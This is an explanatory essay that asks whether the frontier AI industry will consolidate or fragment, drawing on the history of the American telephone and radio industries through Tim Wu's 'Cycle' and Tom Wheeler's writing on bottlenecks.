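# Will frontier AI consolidate or fragment? What past communications industries suggest

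## What does the history of communications industries predict about AI?

The American telephone, radio and film industries each began with many competing firms, and within a few decades one company or a small group of companies controlled each industry. Several writers on technology policy expect artificial intelligence to consolidate in the same way, with sales and control concentrated in fewer firms. The opposite is fragmentation, in which sales and control spread over more firms, or the market splits into separate national or specialist markets. The dispute is chiefly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the best known of them and sell access over the internet.

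### The Cycle and the Kronos effect

The best-known statement of the historical pattern is *The Master Switch* (2010) by Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, who calls it the Cycle. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, a review of the book by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, sets out its stages. A new medium appears, and its early enthusiasts expect it to produce a better society. Almost anyone can enter the business. Customers then grow dissatisfied with poor quality and unreliable service, while older firms see a threat to their revenue. This allows a mogul to take over the industry, often with the federal government's help, and bring order to it. Wu grants that a "golden age" follows, but the medium is now "strictly controlled by a single corporation or cartel", and it stays closed until a new invention restarts the Cycle.

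Because customers are already dissatisfied when the mogul arrives, he gives them something they want, and the public may half welcome the closing of an industry. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain told a similar story about personal computers and the internet. As The American Prospect (2011) summarised it in a review of Wu's book, open machines attract viruses and other mischief, and people retreat to safe, well-designed devices that one company controls, such as the iPhone.

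Established firms also fight potential successors. Wu calls this the Kronos effect, after the Greek god who ate his children to keep them from dethroning him. A dominant company tries "to consume its potential successors in their infancy" (quoted in Aronson (2011), *Tim Wu, The Master Switch*), and may buy the newcomer or suppress the invention. In the 1930s an engineer named Hickman at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, demonstrated an answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T ordered the laboratory to stop all research into magnetic storage and concealed the work, which came to light only in the 1990s, when the historian Mark Clark found Hickman's notebook in the company archive. According to Wu, as quoted in Alleyne (2026), *The Master Switch in 2026*, the managers had feared that people would give up the telephone if someone might be recording them.

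A dominant company can absorb or suppress a rival technology while it is still new only if it recognises the threat. Western Union, which dominated the telegraph industry, declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in 1877.

How firmly Wu meant all this as a prediction is less clear than the book's tone suggests. Wu describes the progression from open to closed as "so common as to seem inevitable", in a passage that *Quote from The Master Switch by Tim Wu* (2017) reproduces. Yet when a reviewer for Fortune argued that digital technology had broken the Cycle, Wu (2010), in *The end of Internet history?*, answered that the question remained open. Three economic forces made Wu expect a repeat:

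- network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as others join (Wu's example was Facebook)
- economies of scale, which lower the average cost of a product as a firm makes more of it
- high initial costs with low running costs, as with a search engine, which is expensive to start and relatively cheap to keep going

Wu also cited human nature as a pressure toward consolidation, since people who gain power usually try to keep it. But he thought the internet's design might protect it, because it separates the transport of data from the applications and content it carries. Venture capitalists were also funding challenges to monopolies, whereas in the 1910s J.P. Morgan had denied credit to AT&T's rivals, and Americans admired size less than they once had. Wu's theory is therefore better read as a list of pressures toward consolidation, with a claim that they usually prevail.

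### How the argument reached AI

Wu returned to the subject in *The Age of Extraction* (2025), a book about Amazon, Google and other platforms and what they take from the businesses that depend on them. Wu asks whether AI will "fortify the platforms or displace them" (quoted in Feng 2025). In the Cycle, AI is therefore both a young industry that might close and the invention that might break open the closed industry before it.

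Wu leans towards the gloomier answer. According to his book, as reported by Washington Monthly (2025), AI's market structure appears "headed in the direction of reinforcing" the large platforms' advantage. The review notes that Microsoft backs OpenAI and Amazon backs Anthropic, while Google and Meta develop their own models and control important channels to customers. If that is right, one of Wu's hopes from 2010 looks weaker, because some of the plentiful capital for AI challengers comes from the firms they would have to challenge. In the podcast interview *‘The Age of Extraction’* (Turner Lee and Wu, 2025), Wu said history works in "giant cycles" and raised the same danger. He said AI could force the platforms to improve, but they may buy the challengers off first. This would be another case of the Kronos effect, with incumbents that recognised the threat early.

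Wu does not think any of this makes consolidation technically necessary. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Kim (2026) notes in *Tim Wu, The Age of Extraction* that Wu considers claims that technology platforms are natural monopolies premature and dangerous. The remedies in Wu's book include "quarantines", which would stop a platform from using its existing monopoly to dominate a new market such as AI.

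Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission (the American telecommunications regulator), makes the comparison with AI more directly in Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), adapted from a January speech at the European Parliament. He argues that open internet standards let today's large platforms reach customers without anyone's permission, but that once dominant, the platforms closed their own systems and made it hard for customers to leave. Wheeler thinks they are bringing the same methods to AI, and he identifies data, computing power and models as the chokepoints. A firm that controls one of them can decide which other firms get to compete.

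In *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (Brookings, 2026), Wheeler describes how telephone service became a natural monopoly and how, in exchange, the operator had to give other users and networks access on equal terms. In the late 1960s, that duty helped government researchers link their computers over telephone lines, which began the internet. Entrepreneurs then built freely on the internet until a handful of companies came to dominate search, social media, mobile operating systems and digital advertising. Wheeler describes a sequence in which early openness is followed by consolidation around bottlenecks and then by a political effort to rebalance power. He writes that leading AI developers "appear to be entering the middle phase".

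This pattern closely resembles the Cycle but ends differently. In Wu's version, an invention usually starts the next turn, though politics has much to do with whether it succeeds. Wheeler expects society to confront the bottleneck, and writes to speed that up. The same March essay warns against assuming that the future will behave like the past. Wheeler (2026), in *Governing the AI Transition*, argues for studying the Telecommunications Act of 1996 "not because AI is telecom" (quoted in Mireles (2026), *Regulating AI*) but because technological transitions produce bottlenecks. By November Wheeler had added another route to consolidation, which requires neither a mogul nor dissatisfied customers. A crash like those of the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their weaker rivals, according to the summary of Wheeler (2026), *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*.

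Wheeler's essays are advocacy, supported by two precedents and a few figures. They establish that bottlenecks could form at some points in the AI industry. Whether a bottleneck at one point closes the whole industry depends on what "closed" means, and both writers use the term loosely.

### Three meanings of "open"

In a talk at Harvard Law School, Wu used "closed" to describe a market structure that results from consolidation and monopoly. But Decherney and colleagues found that each of the three telephone episodes in *The Master Switch* relies on a different definition of openness. AI engineers use "open" in yet another sense. These usages raise at least three questions, which can have different answers for the same industry at the same time.

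**Competition.** How many independent firms sell the product? This is the question about consolidation proper.

**Access** refers to whether outsiders can build on the product without the owner's permission and on the same terms as everyone else. Zittrain calls technologies that allow this "generative".

**Copying** concerns whether others can reproduce the technology and run it themselves. In AI, anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. These parameters are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Customers can use a closed model only through a service from its developer or a partner.

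AT&T shows that an industry can be open to copying without being open to competition. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by opening its patents, so that other companies could use its inventions, but it remained the national telephone monopoly for almost three more decades. Access to its network was only partly open. Researchers could send computer data over the lines, but AT&T long fought to keep other companies' equipment off the network. More recently, Google has made Android's code public, yet it exerts immense control over the project, as Alleyne complains.

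AI can show the opposite pattern, in which suppliers compete but access to their products is insecure. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe what happened to Windsurf, which sold an AI tool for writing software. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the company's access to the Claude models. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company that was becoming tied to a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler treat the episode as an abuse by a dominant supplier, but it was also a product of rivalry between two suppliers, since a monopolist would have had no rival to worry about. Treating it as evidence of consolidation therefore confuses access with competition.

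The ability to copy AI models affects competition but does not determine it. Many companies can run the same open-weight model and undercut each other on price, even if only one developer has the money to train its successor.

### The layers of the industry

The AI industry is made up of layers, together called the AI stack. Chips, at the bottom, carry out the calculations. Cloud companies install thousands of them in data centres and rent out time on them. Chips and data centres together are known as compute. Developers use compute and large quantities of data to train models. Other companies write applications, such as a medical diagnostics tool or a coding assistant, which send requests to a model and present its answers. These requests go through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules for how one program may call on another. Whoever owns the API can change those rules.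 According to Wheeler's January essay, hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed the API for its GPT-3.5 model. The public reaches applications through distribution channels, such as search engines and phones.

One layer of the AI industry can consolidate while another fragments. Ramzanali and Wheeler report that nine in ten of the companies that joined the start-up programme Y Combinator in summer 2025 had built their business on AI from the beginning, and that nearly all of these depended on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for models. The application layer thus had many new firms but three main suppliers. At the layer below, Wheeler says three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) reports him giving this figure for AI compute, which is a different quantity because much cloud computing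 has nothing to do with AI.

Fragmentation in one layer of the industry can lead to consolidation in another. If many developers offered models of about equal quality, none could charge much, and the profit might go to whoever owned the data centres. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that owners of AI infrastructure may be able to collect such revenue, unlike owners in past booms, though it describes research on open-weight models as a possible counterweight. In the layer closest to users, Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, fears a monopoly or oligopoly in personal agents, the programs that book restaurants or compare insurance plans on a user's behalf. A firm could dominate that layer without training the best model.

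Firms can also integrate vertically, which means that one firm owns successive layers of the industry. Google trains models and puts them into its own search engine and email. Anthropic sells Claude to makers of coding tools and also sells its own coding tool. Vertical integration gives a firm reasons to restrict competitors' access to the layers it owns, but the number of firms in each layer may stay the same.

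### What would count as consolidation

The forecast is worth testing only if it can fail. Wu's end state requires control by a single corporation or cartel, so three developers that undercut each other's prices do not meet it, however large they are.

Testing the weaker claim, that the model layer will settle with fewer firms, requires a measure of concentration. Economists commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), three equal firms score about 3,333, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Consolidation would mean that the index for sales of model access rises over several years, and that no new frontier developer replaces one that fails or sells out. A developer that another firm controls should not count as separate, even if its products carry its own name. Fragmentation would mean that the index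 falls because new developers reach the frontier and retain paying customers for their frontier models.

A split of the world market along national lines would also count as fragmentation, but a single world index would be misleading in that case. Suppose one American firm supplied half the world, one Chinese firm supplied the other half, and neither could sell to the other's customers. The world index would be 5,000, the same as for two equal competitors, even though every customer faced a monopoly. Concentration therefore needs to be measured separately in each national market.

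The index also doesn't detect collusion, since three firms that fix prices together score the same as three that compete. A test for a cartel therefore has to examine whether the leading developers set prices or terms jointly, and whether a customer that one of them refuses can buy from another. Sales figures also understate the use of open-weight models, which people can download free, so any measure of market share should include usage as well as revenue. Wheeler cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models had about 80% of usage but 96% of revenue.

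The same three or four developers might also keep competing for many years with roughly steady shares, which would be neither consolidation nor fragmentation. The strong form of the forecast would then have failed, but the industry still wouldn't be open in the old sense.

The telephone industry took about 27 years to close, from the expiry of Bell's first patents in 1894 to the 1921 act of Congress that, in Wu's account, sealed the monopoly. Film took perhaps fifteen. If AI takes as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, it will close between the late 2030s and the end of the 2040s. AI may well move faster than film did, but lively competition in 2026 is weak evidence against the Cycle, much as competition among telephone companies would have been in 1898.

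## Why did the American telephone industry go from monopoly to competition and back?

By 1898, the fifth year of open competition in the American telephone industry, more than a thousand new companies had started. Competition began when the last of Alexander Graham Bell's basic patents expired, ending the legal monopoly of the company that owned them. By the mid-1920s competition had disappeared, and each town had one telephone company. Historians agree on this sequence but disagree about why competition ended. If one large company could provide service more cheaply than several, an AI industry with similar costs might also become a monopoly. If competition ended through mergers that governments could have stopped, the return to monopoly was much less certain.

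### A monopoly based on patents

According to Decherney and colleagues, Western Union turned down Bell's patents and later offered 250 times the original price, but Bell's owners refused. From 1878 Western Union also ran its own telephone service, with instruments by Thomas Edison and Elisha Gray, until Bell sued for patent infringement. In 1879 the two companies settled by dividing the market. *Telephomania* (2014), a study of the early city telephone companies, begins with this agreement, and Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997) gives the terms. Western Union would leave the telephone business for seventeen years and sell Bell its exchanges, the offices that connect calls between subscribers. Bell would stay out of telegraphy and pay Western Union 20% of its telephone rentals. The telephone industry therefore did not start with the open period that the Cycle requires, but grew up as a closed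 system beside the closed telegraph system.

Bell charged $14 a year to lease a telephone that cost about $4 to make, and it sued imitators. In 1884 a company in Utica, New York, signed up 300 subscribers within about five months, before a patent suit shut it down.

Bell also had a narrow idea of who wanted a telephone. Theodore Vail, its general manager until 1887, modelled the network on the telegraph, as a service for businesses in the main commercial cities. In 1895 the 346 largest cities had 27% of the population and 83% of Bell's subscribers. Even where Bell offered service, its lines often led to distant cities rather than nearby towns. Its 500 subscribers in Quincy, Illinois, could telephone Springfield and Peoria, each more than a hundred miles away, but nowhere else in their own county.

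### The independents

Bell's first patent expired in March 1893 and its second in January 1894, according to Mises Wire. The companies that then entered the market, known as independents, did best where Bell had built least, in the market towns and farming counties of the Midwest. Decherney and colleagues divide them into two groups. Merchants and bankers financed commercial companies that hoped to replace Bell. Farmers' cooperatives strung their own lines because they wanted cheap telephone service, and many did not mind whose network they joined.

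By 1897 both Bell and the commercial independents had decided against interconnection, which would have let customers of one network call customers of another. A business that wanted to reach everybody in town had to pay for two telephones.

Mueller argues that this nuisance made the competition stronger. In 1894 the manager of an independent exchange in Mt. Sterling, Kentucky, asked Bell to run a line into his office so that his subscribers could call Lexington, about thirty miles away. He was prepared to build his own line if Bell refused, so without a connection he had a reason to build a rival network instead of supplying traffic to Bell's. Bell was under the same pressure, and between 1894 and 1907 it opened about 3,500 exchanges in towns of under 10,000 people, three times as many as it had opened in places of all sizes in the previous seventeen years.

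Customers gained a good deal from competition. The average monthly price of local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900. When AT&T, by then the parent company of the Bell System, compared 39 cities in 1909, it found 11.2 telephones per hundred people in cities with competition and 8.2 in those without. Competitors may have chosen the more promising cities, but AT&T's own comptroller attributed part of the difference to lower prices. By 1920, 39% of American farms had a telephone, against 30% of all households, which nobody at Bell had expected in the 1880s.

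In 1907 the independents had 3.1 million telephones and Bell had 3.0 million. This slight lead exaggerates their strength, because Bell had begun to let independents connect to its lines where the two did not compete. By January 1908 companies with about 830,000 of the independent telephones had accepted. Mueller's tables, together with the totals that Decherney and colleagues cite, make it possible to separate the ownership of telephones from the network they belonged to:

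| Date | Owned by Bell | Owned by independents | Outside Bell's network | Towns of 5,000 or more with rival systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 95% | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| 1897 | 81% | 19% | 19% | 23% |
| 1902 | about 55% | about 45% | 41% | 55% |
| 1907 | 49% | 51% | 37% | 57% |
| End of 1913 | 55% | 45% | 15% | 37% |
| Early 1980s | over 80% | under 20% | none | none |

### How Bell recovered

In the usual account, which Wu largely follows, Vail returned as president of AT&T in 1907 with J.P. Morgan's money. He bought up independents, and the rest could not survive without a long-distance network to match AT&T's.

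Good evidence supports the part about Morgan. In the autumn of 1910, Vail and a representative of the Morgan bank invited independent leaders to a Chicago hotel. About twenty-five came, and Vail proposed merging the industry. AT&T would keep most of the large cities and the long-distance lines, and the independents would get the smaller places.

The part about long distance is much weaker. An AT&T study of one Bell company's traffic in 1900 found that 98% of calls from cities with exchanges, and about 95% of those from small-town stations, went no further than fifty miles. The independents used the same technology as Bell over such distances, and AT&T's president admitted in 1903 that the company had no controlling patents on long-distance equipment. Subscribers cared more about calling nearby towns. Decherney and colleagues relate that in Muncie, Indiana, a Bell customer could call Chicago,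 New York or Boston, while an independent's customer could call the neighbouring cities ten and twenty miles away.

Mueller argues that Bell won by connecting to independent companies selectively. Until 1901 it refused to connect to any of them, which left every new exchange it did not own to its rivals. It then began connecting to those that did not compete with it directly, and in October 1907 Vail dropped the requirement that they use Bell's telephones. The share of independent telephones connected to Bell rose from 14% at the start of 1907 to 67% at the start of 1914. Bell's network grew without the expense of new lines, and the independents lost the small exchanges they needed for a rival network.

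The independents tried to prevent this by contract. The United States Telephone Company, which ran long-distance lines in Ohio, had signed local exchanges to ninety-nine-year contracts that barred them from connecting to any other long-distance company. In 1908 sixteen exchanges in Ohio and Indiana broke their contracts and connected to Bell. The company sued, and in 1909 the court threw out the contracts as monopolistic. The judge imagined twenty long-distance companies serving one exchange, but Bell benefited most. Bell also cut its long-distance prices in Ohio, which raised the local Bell company's traffic by 53% and reduced its revenue by only 12%. The United States Telephone Company eventually came under Morgan's control.

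Costs had less to do with Bell's recovery than the term "natural monopoly" suggests. By 1881 Bell's managers had discovered that the average cost of serving a subscriber rose as an exchange grew, because switchboards and wiring became more elaborate. The independents discovered this later, after many had won permission to enter a city by promising low prices, which the city then wrote into the permit. By 1906 independents in St. Louis, Cleveland, Pittsburgh and elsewhere were asking for increases of 20 to 50%. Absorbing a rival's customers therefore did not make a local exchange cheaper to run per subscriber. A single system mostly benefited the subscribers, who could reach everyone through one telephone.

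### Did Bell drive its rivals out?

*Preying for Monopoly?* (Weiman and Levin, 1994) puts more weight on Bell's deliberate attacks on its rivals. It studied Southern Bell from 1894 to 1912 and found that the company priced below cost when a competitor appeared. Southern Bell also built lines between towns before there was demand for them, which isolated small independents and forced them to join Bell on Bell's terms. In the larger cities it influenced local regulation, at first to weaken its rivals and eventually to secure a monopoly.

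Mueller doubts that price wars achieved much. Bell's costs were usually higher than its competitors', so it lost more on each cut, and in 1902 AT&T's president wrote that the tactic had "rarely if ever succeeded". This is a fair objection to the simplest theory of predation, in which the dominant firm sells at a loss until the other firm closes. It is a weaker objection to Weiman and Levin's argument that low prices deprived competitors of the cash they needed to expand, even when they stayed in business.

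Gabel (1994) extends the charge of predation to AT&T as a whole. Government regulations and the difficulty of raising capital kept its challengers from entering every market at once, which gave AT&T a first-mover advantage. Yet *AT&T's Strategic Response to Competition* (Nix and Gabel, 1993) finds that AT&T's managers did not use prices to deter entry. The two findings are compatible if Bell kept its prices high until a competitor arrived and then cut them.

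Predation is therefore a credible explanation for the decline of independents in the South, where they were already weak and their networks were often badly built. It explains less about the Midwest, where independents survived years of price cuts. Losing connecting exchanges probably harmed them more than the price cuts did.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

Bell's purchases alarmed the antitrust authorities, and in July 1912 the federal government sued it over its conduct in the Pacific Northwest. On 19 December 1913 Nathan Kingsbury, a vice-president of AT&T, wrote to the Attorney General promising that the company would sell the controlling stake in Western Union it had acquired in 1909, stop buying competing telephone companies, and open its long-distance lines to independents. These promises are known as the Kingsbury Commitment.

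The third promise was worth little. It applied only to exchanges more than fifty miles apart, added ten cents to the price of every call, and did not let Bell's subscribers call the independents' subscribers. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent used it.

It is harder to tell whether the ban on purchases mattered. Wu treats the Commitment as official permission for a monopoly. Decherney and colleagues reply that there was no monopoly yet to permit, since independents still owned 45% of telephones, and that Bell's acquisitions then fell sharply. But two-thirds of the independents' telephones were already connected to Bell, so only about 15% of the country's telephones belonged to a separate network. The fall in acquisitions also began before the letter. A yearly count reproduced by History of Computer Communications has Bell buying 135,924 telephones in 1912 and 19,187 in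 1913, and Kingsbury did not write until 1913 was nearly over. Vail had already postponed purchases in August 1912, a month after the federal suit. Fear of prosecution seems to have reduced the purchases, and the Commitment then kept them between about 23,000 and 34,000 telephones a year until 1916.

In 1917 the figure jumped to 131,853. Decherney and colleagues explain that by then most people likely to want a telephone had one, so independents had to take customers from Bell, and many preferred to sell.

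In 1916, Burt Hubbell, who ran the independent system in western New York and was among the ablest defenders of competition, concluded that the public now wanted one system. His exchange in Buffalo, where Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers, was shrinking despite new automatic equipment and an advertising campaign, while the independent exchange in Jamestown, which was larger than Bell's, was growing. Bell took over Buffalo, and the independents took over Rochester and Jamestown.

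Los Angeles first tried to keep both companies. In a 1915 referendum, residents voted by 63,194 to 14,921 to make them connect calls between their networks. But the city's engineer had estimated that the necessary switching centre would cost $400,000 to build and then at least $500,000 a year, about a third of the two companies' combined revenue. The city instead refused to renew Bell's permit until the companies merged, which they did in 1917. Businesses had been the keenest to end the double service because they disliked paying for two telephones, whereas many households were content with one.

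The Justice Department could have blocked these mergers, but it generally allowed them if local officials and the public approved and Bell gave up about as many telephones elsewhere as it gained. This protected the independents' national share of telephones but did nothing for competition, because a town that went from two telephone companies to one had a monopoly whichever company stayed.

### The federal takeover and the 1921 act

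The federal government took over the telephone system during the First World War and controlled it from 1 August 1918 to 1 August 1919. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, was in charge and wanted to run the telephones as a single service like the post. Within about two weeks he had ordered companies to proceed with their merger plans and had appointed Kingsbury and one other person to a committee to negotiate more. Burleson's office later reported with pride that it had approved thirty-four consolidations of competing systems.

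Decherney and colleagues cite this episode as evidence against the idea that a mogul closed the industry, and the yearly count supports them. Over 1918 and 1919, Bell sold about 182,000 telephones and bought about 161,000. Mergers continued under government control, but they did not increase Bell's own holdings.

Rival exchanges still operated in about 1,000 places after the war. State regulators were also keeping new companies out. In 1912 Ohio's utility commission had refused to let a new company serve the village of New Washington, although it offered lower prices and had the village government's support. The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 removed the main obstacle to further mergers by allowing competing telephone companies to merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. Both Bell and the independents had lobbied for it. From 1921 to 1930 Bell bought just over a million telephones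 and sold about 150,000.

Vail wanted a monopoly and did much to create one, but he also needed independents willing to sell, customers tired of having two telephones, and governments that preferred regulation to competition. Many independents sold out between 1910 and 1913, but others complained to the antitrust authorities, and federal pressure then held back most further purchases until 1917. A stricter antitrust policy, or interconnection while it was still cheap, might have kept more than one company in the large cities.

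### The 1984 breakup and the 1996 act

AT&T remained dominant for another six decades. On 8 January 1982 it announced that it would split itself up to settle a federal antitrust case, and it did so on 1 January 1984 (*Breaking the Connection*, American Heritage, 1985). AT&T kept its long-distance and equipment businesses, and seven regional companies took over the local networks.

The government was concerned about the connection between these businesses. *Local Telephone Pricing* explains that a local company inside the Bell System had reason to favour AT&T's own long-distance service and equipment over those of competitors. The breakup separated the local monopolies from the markets they could distort. *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?* calls this reasoning the "quarantine theory", and Wu now applies the same logic in proposing quarantines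 for technology platforms. The breakup left the local monopolies in place. A household in Chicago could now choose its long-distance company but still had to buy local service from Ameritech.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to bring competition to local service too. It let the regional companies enter the long-distance market if they opened their own networks to competitors. *Competition in Networking*, an early assessment by Jamison, found that the policies under the act had generally helped competition develop. Looking back after thirty years, Wheeler concluded that "scale won". The regional companies merged with one another, and one of them, SBC, bought its former parent, AT&T, in the mid-2000s and took its name.

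Decherney and colleagues object that the new AT&T is much weaker than the old one. It offered local telephone service in only about half the country, and customers had other ways to make a call. By the end of 2008 there were more than 277 million mobile subscriptions, over twice the number of fixed lines, and about 29 million households made calls over the internet. Wheeler is right that the companies reassembled, but they did not recover the old monopoly on telephone calls, mainly because other networks, above all mobile ones, had grown.

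### Competing networks and access to one network

The telephone market was therefore open in quite a different way in 1907 than in 1984. In 1907 the commercial independents had their own wires and exchanges and hoped to replace Bell, so people in a town that Bell served badly could leave it altogether. The long-distance companies of 1984 wanted to sell their service alongside local service and needed Bell's local lines to reach their customers, so they depended on regulators and courts to make Bell treat them fairly. That help was unreliable, because the Federal Communications Commission had sided with AT&T against its long-distance rivals until the courts overruled it.

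A right of access can also reduce the number of competing networks, because a company that can use its rival's lines has less reason to build its own. That was the choice in Mt. Sterling in 1894. An access rule for AI models would create the same problem. If the law had required Anthropic to keep selling Claude to Windsurf, the coding company it cut off in 2025, Windsurf would have been better off. But the rule would not have added a developer of frontier models, and Windsurf would have had less reason to develop its own.

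## Did radio, film and the internet follow the same path?

The American radio, film and personal computer industries all began with many small firms, and one or a few large companies later came to dominate an important part of each. According to the Cycle, an industry is open to entry at first, a mogul closes it, one company or cartel then controls it, and an invention reopens it. The telephone industry was open to entry only after Bell's patents expired, and Vail counts as the mogul who closed it only if he gets credit for much that independents, customers and governments did. The other industries fit about as loosely, though each departs from the Cycle at a different point.

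### Radio stations and the patent pool

In March 1922 the United States had 67 private stations with permission to broadcast to the public. By the end of the year it had more than 500, in every state, according to White's *Broadcasting Becomes Widespread (1922-1923)*. Electrical manufacturers, telephone companies and many educational institutions opened stations, according to Barnouw's *Tower in Babel*. Running a station did not require expertise. The manager of WHAS in Louisville knew almost nothing about radio when he took the job, and most of his first performers were unpaid amateurs. WHAW in Tampa mostly played records.

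Radio had been even more open a few months earlier, when amateurs and experimenters were broadcasting to the public. They became the first people to lose access to radio when the regulator, the Department of Commerce, decided that there were too many of them. From December 1921 it limited public broadcasting to stations that met the standards for a new class of licence.

Meanwhile, the equipment makers were dividing up their side of the business. A good transmitter or receiver used inventions patented by several companies, any of which could sue the others. During the First World War the government let manufacturers use one another's patents, but lawsuits seemed likely once the war ended. General Electric was also negotiating to sell British Marconi exclusive rights to an important long-distance transmitter, and the US Navy objected. In October 1919 General Electric instead set up the Radio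 Corporation of America (RCA), which absorbed Marconi's American business and exchanged rights with the other large patent holders.

The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941) describes the patent-pooling agreements of 1920 and 1921. General Electric and Westinghouse got the exclusive right to make receivers under the pooled patents, and RCA got the exclusive right to sell them. AT&T got the rights to transmitters. The pool ended a deadlock and made its members rich. RCA's sales of radio equipment rose from about $1.5 million in 1921 to about $50 million in 1924.

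AT&T concluded that it alone could sell airtime. Its New York station, WEAF, sold the first slot in August 1922, and AT&T's standard contract forbade buyers of its transmitters to run a station for profit. Some independent stations ignored AT&T's claim, but RCA accepted it and gave its airtime away. AT&T also kept RCA off its telephone lines, the best means of carrying a programme between cities, so RCA had to use telegraph wires. In March 1925 AT&T carried President Coolidge's inauguration on 22 stations, while RCA carried it on four.

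In 1926 AT&T left broadcasting, selling WEAF and its network to RCA for $1 million and promising not to compete for seven years. According to Wu, RCA's David Sarnoff used patent litigation to push AT&T out. RCA put its broadcasting into a new subsidiary, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), which ran two networks, the Red and the Blue. The FCC found that RCA had "a practical monopoly of network broadcasting" for some time afterwards.

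### The interference crisis and the Radio Act of 1927

RCA's monopoly covered networks, but most stations did not belong to one. The broadcast band had 96 channels, too few for the growing number of stations. In November 1925, nearly 600 stations shared them by limiting their power or taking turns, and another 175 applicants were waiting. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, had been assigning frequencies and hours, but in April 1926 a federal court in Illinois held that he had no power to do so. The acting Attorney General agreed in July, and Hoover stopped assigning them the next day.

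Almost 200 new stations went on the air before the following March and used whatever frequencies they liked. Existing stations changed channels and raised their power. The U.S. Supreme Court later described the result: "With everybody on the air, nobody could be heard."

Congress responded in February 1927 with *The Radio Act of 1927*, which allowed private "use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof". A new Federal Radio Commission would issue licences lasting up to three years, according to the Federal Judicial Center, and it had to judge whether a station served the public interest.

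Critics of the act think that Congress deliberately chose the wrong remedy. Reason (2024) points out that the commission itself looked back on 1921 to 1926 as "five years of orderly development". It argues that property rights in frequencies would have dealt with the interference, and that politicians blocked them to keep their authority over radio. A court had begun to recognise such rights in November 1926, when it awarded a broadcaster its frequency on the principle of first use. Clemson University (2017) adds that the large stations expected a public-interest test to keep newcomers out, while Hoover and Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the act, wanted some leverage over what stations broadcast.

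In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (2014), the economist Thomas Hazlett compares this account with two alternatives: that Congress made an error, and that it acted in the public interest. He treats Congress's re-enactment of the whole act in 1934 as key evidence of its intent. By then legislators had seen seven years of results, which makes an error less likely. But they would also have kept the act if they sincerely believed it served the public.

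Radio was fairly orderly while Hoover assigned frequencies and became disorderly when he stopped, so the accounts of "orderly development" and of chaos are easier to reconcile than the two sides suggest. Radio needed some system of exclusive rights, and Congress chose one that let officials control entry.

That control reduced the number of licensed stations. The FCC's yearly figures for NBC's outlets and their share of all licensed stations imply a total of about 730 stations in November 1926 and about 580 at the end of 1933. The Depression explains little of the fall, since the total had already dropped to about 615 at the end of 1929.

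### The networks and the 1941 rules

A network could put an expensive programme on dozens of stations at once, which made networks attractive to advertisers and stations. According to United States Early Radio History, only two national networks joined NBC's over the next decade: the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) in 1927 and Mutual in 1934.

At the end of 1938, NBC and CBS had 267 of the country's 660 commercial stations on their networks. Those 267 included 50 of the 52 clear-channel stations, the class with the widest reach, and accounted for over 85% of all night-time transmitting power. The two companies, including the stations they owned or operated, took just over half of the industry's revenue from airtime, while the Mutual network took about 2%.

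Exclusive contracts with stations, rather than the need for capital, kept new radio networks out. The FCC calculated that NBC and CBS earned $9.28 million from broadcasting in 1938, slightly more than the value of all the tangible property they had invested in it. A new network could have afforded studios but would have struggled to find stations. The standard contract tied a station to NBC or CBS for five years, though the network could leave after one, and generally barred the station from carrying a rival network's programmes. In 1939 Mutual held exclusive rights to baseball's World Series and offered the games to NBC and CBS affiliates in places that had no other station. Both networks invoked their contracts, and thousands of people missed the games.

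Wu says Sarnoff had subdued radio by the mid-1930s. Decherney and colleagues object that Wu leaves out Mutual and barely mentions CBS, which became a serious rival after government pressure made AT&T open its long-distance lines to other networks. This is a good objection to calling radio a monopoly, but radio still wasn't open, because two companies with long exclusive contracts could keep a third one small.

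The FCC licensed stations, not networks, so it used station licences to restrict the contracts between them. On 2 May 1941 it adopted eight rules, including one that refused a licence to any station that had promised to carry only one network. The rules also cut the maximum contract length from five years to one, which the FCC soon raised to two. Others protected a station's right to turn down programmes and to set its own advertising prices. The seventh rule denied a licence to any station affiliated with a company that ran two overlapping networks at the same time, as NBC did.

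In 1943 RCA sold its Blue network, even though the rule that would have required the sale was not in force. The FCC had suspended that rule, the seventh, indefinitely in October 1941, before it took effect. When the networks' challenge reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Broadcasting Co., Inc. et al. v. United States et al* (1943), the justices upheld the FCC's power to make such rules but declined to consider the seventh because its enforcement was not imminent. Edward Noble, who had made his money in Life Savers sweets, paid $8 million for the network, which had 155 affiliated stations and became ABC. Time's *Radio* attributed the sale to the FCC's decision that no company should own two networks. The usual account, which The American Prospect follows, is that the rules forced RCA to sell. This is nearly right, since the FCC could revive the suspended rule and that threat was apparently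 enough.

The sale gave the four national networks four separate owners, but it created no new channels. In the mid-1950s, a U.S. Senate document complained that CBS and NBC still had "a first and binding call" on the best hours of most of the top television stations.

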